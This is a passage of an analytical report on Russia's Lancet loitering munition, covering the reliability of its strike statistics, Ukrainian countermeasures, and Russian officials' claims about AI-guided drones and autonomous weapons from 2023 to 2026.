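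The 77.7 per cent hit rate covers only filmed attacks that somebody chose to publish, so it is almost certainly higher than the rate for all Lancets launched. Russian units choose which videos to publish, and a Lancet that loses its signal or never finds its target leaves little worth showing. LostArmour is not neutral either. The journalist David Hambling, quoted in Isegoria's *The Lancet operates in a hunter-killer team* (2025), wrote that it has a semi-official role supplying data to ZALA.

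The change over time may be more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the same bias affects both periods. Among the uses added after February 2024, the share of targets destroyed fell from 31 to 23 per cent, while the share with no confirmed result rose from 8 to 20 per cent. Better protection around Ukrainian guns would explain the fall, and greater Russian losses of the reconnaissance drones that film the impacts would explain the rise.

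Even by LostArmour's count, Russia used nearly four Lancets for each target destroyed, which cost about $133,000 at Bendett's price. Any unfilmed failures would raise both figures. But a modern Western howitzer costs millions, and damaged ones also spend time under repair, so Russia probably still inflicted losses worth far more than the Lancets it used.

ZALA reports a better record for the Lancet than its source does. ZALA's *From artillery to the navy* cites open sources for more than 4,000 uses of the Lancet and says that these destroyed more than 1,070 towed howitzers. *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* gave the same figures in November 2025. Ten months earlier, LostArmour had counted only 738 destroyed targets of all kinds, and 760 howitzers attacked. ZALA's number is not credible as a count of howitzers destroyed, though it makes sense as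 a count of howitzers attacked.

### The effect on Ukrainian artillery

Evidence of the Lancet's success comes from British and Ukrainian assessments as well as Russian footage. In November 2023 the British Ministry of Defence judged it highly likely to be one of the most effective new capabilities Russia had fielded in Ukraine over the previous year. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote that it was "quite difficult" to counter.

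Kaushal and Cranny-Evans explain that Russia needed the Lancet because by 2023 Western-supplied guns were more accurate than Russian ones and sometimes outranged them. Russian crews who moved closer to fire back risked being hit. Russia's laser-guided Krasnopol shell reached only 25 kilometres, while the Lancet could attack the same guns from further away, without bringing a howitzer forward.

LostArmour recorded 777 strikes in 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024, about 1,300 of the latter against artillery, including rocket launchers. If filmed strikes roughly follow production, the managers who forecast in February 2024 that production would multiply were right that it would rise. Recorded strikes peaked at 302 in May 2024. Russia must have either stockpiled Lancets or begun making them faster, according to Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine*. More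 than a third of that month's strikes were in the Kharkiv region, where Russia had just opened a new offensive, and other units received only a few Lancets. This suggests that there were not enough Lancets for the whole front, which is consistent with Shoigu saying "most of the tasks" rather than "all".

It is less clear whether the Lancet also saved Russia shells. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans compared weekly Lancet strikes with Russian shelling in three sectors over about 130 weeks. Shelling tended to be lower when Lancet use was higher, with correlations of around -0.3, where 0 would mean no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. They then tested whether increases in Lancet use came before the drops in shelling. The estimated effect was largest after three weeks, but its margin of error included zero. Russia may have fired fewer shells because it had Lancets, or it may have used Lancets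 because it was short of shells.

The accounts from gun crews are stronger evidence. Ukrainian gunners put up nets, left their guns after firing, and moved between "cold" hides for shelter and "hot" hides for shooting. These precautions took time that crews could otherwise have spent firing, even when no Lancet hit anything.

### Interceptors and a smaller role

ZALA responded to the nets with a laser sensor that detonates the warhead a short distance from the target. Ukraine then found a better countermeasure. During 2024 it began using fast quadcopters, adapted from FPV drones, to destroy the ZALA reconnaissance drones that found targets and relayed signals. Kulakova reports in *Ukraine's FPV Drones Slash Russian Lancet Attacks, Reducing Strikes by 90%* that LostArmour's monthly count of Lancet strikes fell from 180 in August to 24 in November.

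The headline exaggerates the fall. The November figure covered only part of the month, as Isegoria's fuller quotation shows. At that pace, the whole month would have brought 40 to 50 strikes, a drop of about three-quarters. The 90 per cent figure comes from Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian activist who raises money for drones, and he was describing Russian reconnaissance drones and their strikes deep in the rear. The fall was still steep, and it showed a weakness in the relay, which Shoigu had told the makers to improve nine months earlier. The relay let the Lancet fly further but made each attack depend on a slow aircraft circling overhead.

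Lancet strikes partly recovered. ZALA (2025) claimed that Lancets destroyed some 200 pieces of equipment in January and February of that year. The total number of recorded uses rose from 2,806 in January to just over 4,000 in November, or roughly 115 a month, compared with 150 a month in 2024. FPV drones, by then far more numerous, took over much of the work nearer the front.

The Lancet became one of several Russian strike drones. Russian forces used it with FPV drones against traffic on Ukrainian supply roads in 2025, according to ISW's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction*. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, flies it alongside FPV drones and the cheap plywood Molniya, and mainly targets drone crews, radars, jammers, communications equipment and supply routes. ZALA claims that Lancets destroyed more than ten unmanned boats in the Black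 Sea in 2025.

Sources disagree about how useful the Lancet was in 2026. ZALA (2026) lists anti-aircraft systems among the targets hit in February 2026 and claims strikes at more than 100 kilometres. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian drone soldier quoted by Ukrainska Pravda, says that Russian videos have not shown long-range Lancet strikes on high-end air defences for some time. Both have an interest in what they claim, but Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, also thinks that interceptors are making the Lancet less effective, and ZALA has had to add a system for dodging them.

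Demand in Russia may have eased as well. In November 2023 the head of the state arms exporter said Russia was not selling the Lancet abroad because its own forces needed it so badly, but in February 2026 Russia authorised exports.

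## The promise of drones with artificial intelligence

Shoigu had been promising the armed forces artificial intelligence for over a year when he told the managers in Udmurtia that AI in drones was still a problem. He first promised it for command posts, telling senior officers on 10 January 2023 that the ministry would "actively use" AI to improve control and communications, according to TASS's *Control, communications system of Russian Armed Forces to be enhanced with AI* (2023).

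Shoigu was passing on an instruction Putin had given three weeks earlier. On 21 December 2022, Putin told the board's enlarged meeting that the command system needed improvement and that the army should use AI more actively "at all levels of decision-making", according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022). He added that weapons which work quickly and almost automatically had proved the most effective. Putin had already told defence officials in November 2021, before the invasion, to develop drones "through the use of artificial intelligence", as Malay Mail (2021) reported.

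On 9 January 2024, Shoigu said the forces would "continue" to receive new arms, including some based on AI and on "new physical principles", TASS reported. Russian officials use the latter phrase for lasers and other directed-energy weapons. The word "continue" implied that AI weapons were already arriving. He made his remark in Udmurtia on 10 February, and on 20 February he told TASS that AI "comes next".

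Four days later, Shoigu visited a command post of the Centre group of forces, which had just captured Avdiivka in eastern Ukraine, and promised the troops that the armed forces would receive drones controlled with the help of AI. Sputnik's *Regular Units for Use of Drones Created in Russian Armed Forces* (2024) carries the ministry's statement, which is mostly about new permanent drone units and the more than 700 targets that attack drones had reportedly destroyed near Avdiivka in two weeks. The statement mentions the AI drones in one sentence and doesn't specify a model, quantity or date.

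*Artificial Intelligence Drones to Appear in Russian Army*, an article on the Russian website Pervy Technicheskiy, adds that troops fighting in Ukraine would get the first of these drones. It quotes Shoigu as saying, "This is becoming a rather serious weapon." The article calls it "clear" that there would be hundreds of them, but gives no source.

Bailey, Wolkov and colleagues (2024), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 24, 2024*, thought Shoigu was probably referring to lethal autonomous systems, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. His words allow that reading, but they could also describe a much more modest use of AI.

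### What "artificial intelligence" can mean

AI in a command post is usually software that helps officers make decisions. Reports arrive from drones, radars and patrols faster than anyone can read them. The software merges duplicates, puts the results on a map, marks what looks urgent and may suggest which battery should fire. An officer then accepts, changes or ignores the suggestion. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), Zysk's study of Russian military AI, describes a command system of this kind called ISBU. It offers commanders possible courses of action and was reportedly first tested in a 2019 exercise. So the ministry had already been working on such software for years when Shoigu announced more of it in January 2023.

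Terminal guidance software runs on the drone during the last part of its flight. The operator finds a target through the camera and marks it. The software stores an image of that patch, searches for it in the next frame and measures how far it has moved from the centre. It then steers the drone to bring the patch back towards the centre, and repeats this many times a second until impact. It can track a tank without recognising it as one. The operator chooses the target, but can no longer call off the attack if the radio link then fails.

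Automatic target recognition requires a neural network trained on large numbers of labelled pictures. In each frame, the network draws boxes around objects and gives each one a category, such as "truck", and a confidence score. A person still decides whether to attack if the boxes only appear on an operator's screen. If the drone instead dives at whatever scores high enough, people make their decisions earlier, when they set the minimum score and choose the area to send the drone to.

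### Why jamming made terminal guidance valuable

The pilot of an FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one for video and one for commands. Both get worse as the drone drops towards its target, because trees and hills block them and many vehicles carry jammers. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last seconds, when accuracy matters most. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its final 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and software that can steer it for that long makes a jammer on the target nearly useless.

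Lock-on software helps much less when the jammer is further from the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes the head of a Ukrainian drone company complaining that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets, so drones lost contact early. Another Ukrainian manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away and that homing on moving targets was unreliable. If a drone loses its signal two kilometres from the target and the software can lock on only within 500 metres, nothing guides it over the 1.5 kilometres in between unless it can also navigate by itself.

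Both armies also found a simpler way to avoid jamming, which was to control drones through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them. Russia began using such drones in large numbers in mid-2024. The cable's weight leaves less capacity for batteries or explosives, however, so terminal guidance remained useful. By November 2024 Ukraine was using dozens of AI systems on its drones. Early tests suggested that drones with these systems hit their targets far more often, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, but only a small part of the fleet had them.

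### The Lancet's lock-on

When Shoigu made his promise, the Lancet was the Russian drone most plausibly described as using AI. The staff in Udmurtia made only modest claims to him. A Kalashnikov employee said that the company was working on automatic guidance for its loitering munitions, which "already works by coordinates", www1.ru reported. Flying to coordinates requires an autopilot and a satellite receiver, and the basic Shahed does it without AI. ZALA's staff described research into data processing and navigation that would help join the company's products into a planned single system for attacking targets automatically.

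The Lancet's makers had gone further in their advertising. They had promoted the Lancet-3 as able to identify and attack targets autonomously, but nobody had verified this, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in early February 2024. Freedberg (2024), in *The revolution that wasn’t*, an article for Breaking Defense, cited her judgement and noted that since the autumn many Russian strike videos had shown a box following the target across the operator's screen, with the message "target locked". Some kind of software was evidently tracking objects, but a viewer could not tell whether it was also steering the drone or just helping the operator to see.

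The function seems to have failed at least once. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from late January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. On 14 February, Hambling pointed out in Forbes that the box and the message had been missing from all Lancet videos for about two weeks. He concluded that the developers had released the function too early and then withdrawn it.

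Pettyjohn and two other specialists told Freedberg that this was probably right, although one of them, Alexander Kott, doubted that anyone could confirm it independently. The evidence is thin, since somebody could have removed the box from the published recordings while the function stayed in use.

If Hambling was right, the lock-on function disappeared around the end of January, less than two weeks before Shoigu said at the Lancet's factory that AI still needed work. His remark would then have fairly described the most advanced product in front of him. The remark also makes the promise of 24 February look hasty.

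According to Best of AI's summary of Hambling's article, the Lancet used an Nvidia Jetson TX2 module at the time. Identifying the module does not show which program it ran or whether the Lancet could steer itself.

In later accounts, a person still chooses the target. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites an interview with a Lancet operator who said that in the final approach he could switch on an aid called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast-moving vehicles. CSIS connects this with IRRA, the software that ZALA's civilian drones use to spot fires and faults in energy installations. The connection is tentative because it rests mostly on the similar name. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a Ukrainian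 naval drone thought the Lancet's path looked like that of a human pilot.

### Ambitions and means

Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, finished her study before Shoigu began promising AI drones. She describes a Russian leadership that wanted AI urgently, partly because it hoped to catch up with the West cheaply and partly because it feared its rivals would get it first. More than 100 types of unmanned vehicle were being researched, developed, tested or introduced, and the defence ministry had set up an AI department in 2021. But very little had reached the forces, which Zysk took as a sign that Russian military AI was still immature.

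Planned government funding for civilian AI was falling. The 2019 AI plan estimated a need for 56.8 billion roubles over four years, or about 14 billion a year. The December 2022 version provided 24.6 billion over seven years, or about 3.5 billion a year. Military spending on AI is secret, and Zysk did not claim that it had also fallen, but the defence ministry hoped to draw much of its technology from the civilian sector. Many of that sector's programmers left Russia after the invasion and the mobilisation of September 2022, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the country.

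Zysk doubted that Russia could adopt military AI widely in the short or medium term, though she warned against dismissing its ambitions. That was a good forecast for 2023 and 2024, but she was probably too pessimistic about Russia's AI work under sanctions. In January 2023 Russia's Ministry of Digital Development argued that sanctions had not held this work back, since most algorithms were free to download, but Zysk thought the real situation was bleak. For drones, the ministry turned out to be largely right about the software. The V2U, a Russian strike drone of 2025, reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available network for detecting objects, on an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian unmanned systems came from companies based in the United States. Making a drone follow a patch of pixels takes a tiny fraction of the computing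 power that a leading AI company needs, and Russia could get that much despite the embargo.

Her criticism of top-down innovation has held up better. Kronshtadt, which makes the large Orion drone and depends on state contracts, had been promoting software for drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no sign that it ever reached the front. Volunteers working in garages developed the Molniya, and the state paid to expand production once the drone had proved effective.

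### What arrived after Shoigu

On 17 December 2025 Belousov told the year-end board meeting that deliveries of unmanned systems with "artificial intelligence elements" had begun that year. According to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*, he named automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation, and said that volumes would increase exponentially in 2026. TASS gives no starting quantity, so readers cannot work out how many systems this would mean, as with Shoigu's multiples.

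In June 2026 Belousov told war correspondents that Russian drones used AI to lock onto targets and navigate. Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, used "target recognition" in its headline but "automatic locking" in its summary. The difference matters because far more Russian drones seem to have locking than recognition.

The clearest case is the Molniya, whose mass-produced versions all now have a basic homing system, according to CSIS. The operator locks onto a target, and the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against roughly 400 Lancets. The Lancet figure is more than three times LostArmour's monthly average for filmed Lancet attacks that year. In February 2024, Pettyjohn had doubted that on-board AI would spread in this war, because armies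 bought small drones for their low price. The Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and even a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link costs around $5,000.

Russia's V2U drones could find, classify and attack targets without an operator's approval, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert reported a group of six drones with differently coloured wings, apparently V2Us. The institute said Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day in what looked like tests. That was about 1 per cent of the 4,000 FPV drones reaching the front each day. The institute concluded that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

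V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. CSIS considers the V2U likely to be fully autonomous. A drone that only flies a programmed route could also lack a modem, so the case for autonomy depends on the on-board software and how the drones behaved. In one reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route when they detected a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then struck.

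Claims about the Geran are harder to check. Andrei Kartapolov, who heads the defence committee of Russia's lower house, said in March 2026 that new Gerans could regroup in flight and work out how to attack "independently", according to TASS's *Russian Armed Forces already using AI in combat*. He has reason to impress people, and the interview includes no evidence for the claim. The OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a "Geran Seeker" that recognises targets and can finish an attack after losing contact with its operator.

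### Late deliveries or early trials

If Shoigu meant regular supply, then by Belousov's account the first deliveries came between ten and twenty-two months after the promise, when Shoigu had already left the ministry. He gave no date, so they were not strictly late, but soldiers who heard in February 2024 that they would "receive" such drones are unlikely to have expected to wait until 2025.

It seems more likely that he meant trial batches. Lancets with some form of lock-on had been at the front since 2023, so small numbers of experimental drones were not new. Developers first showed and tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with target homing, in June 2024 and announced serial production only in May 2025. Shoigu could have had in mind a product not yet in serial production, since he knew that the technology still had problems. On this reading, Belousov was counting from when the ministry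 began taking regular deliveries.

First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov departed from Belousov's dates in February 2025, when he said that neural networks were "already being integrated" into military equipment, according to TASS's *AI already being integrated into Russian equipment* (2025). The phrase could describe anything from a laboratory prototype to a weapon in service, and Shoigu's "continue to equip", from January 2024, was equally vague.

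### Who decides to fire

No report of Shoigu's AI statements from 2023 and 2024 records him discussing whether a human must approve an attack, or what should happen if the software picks the wrong target. His closest recorded remark is from before the war, and it presents independence as an advantage. In May 2021 he announced that Russia had begun mass production of combat robots, according to RT's *‘Weapons of the future’* (2021). Al Jundi, a military magazine in the United Arab Emirates, quoted him as saying that they were not experimental models but real robots "able to fight independently". Almost two years later, Zysk still described the tracked Uran-9, one of Russia's main combat robots, as due for "experimental military service".

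According to Zysk, Russia's official diplomatic position is that losing meaningful human control over autonomous weapons is unacceptable and that responsibility lies with whoever operates or programs them. Russia also maintains that nobody can define "meaningful" without politicising the matter, and it opposes any binding treaty. In July 2022 it told the United Nations that autonomous weapons could reduce mistakes because they do not feel fear, panic or a desire for revenge. Russia's 2021 code of ethics for AI covers only civilian uses, and a draft AI law that the government published in March 2026 exempts defence.
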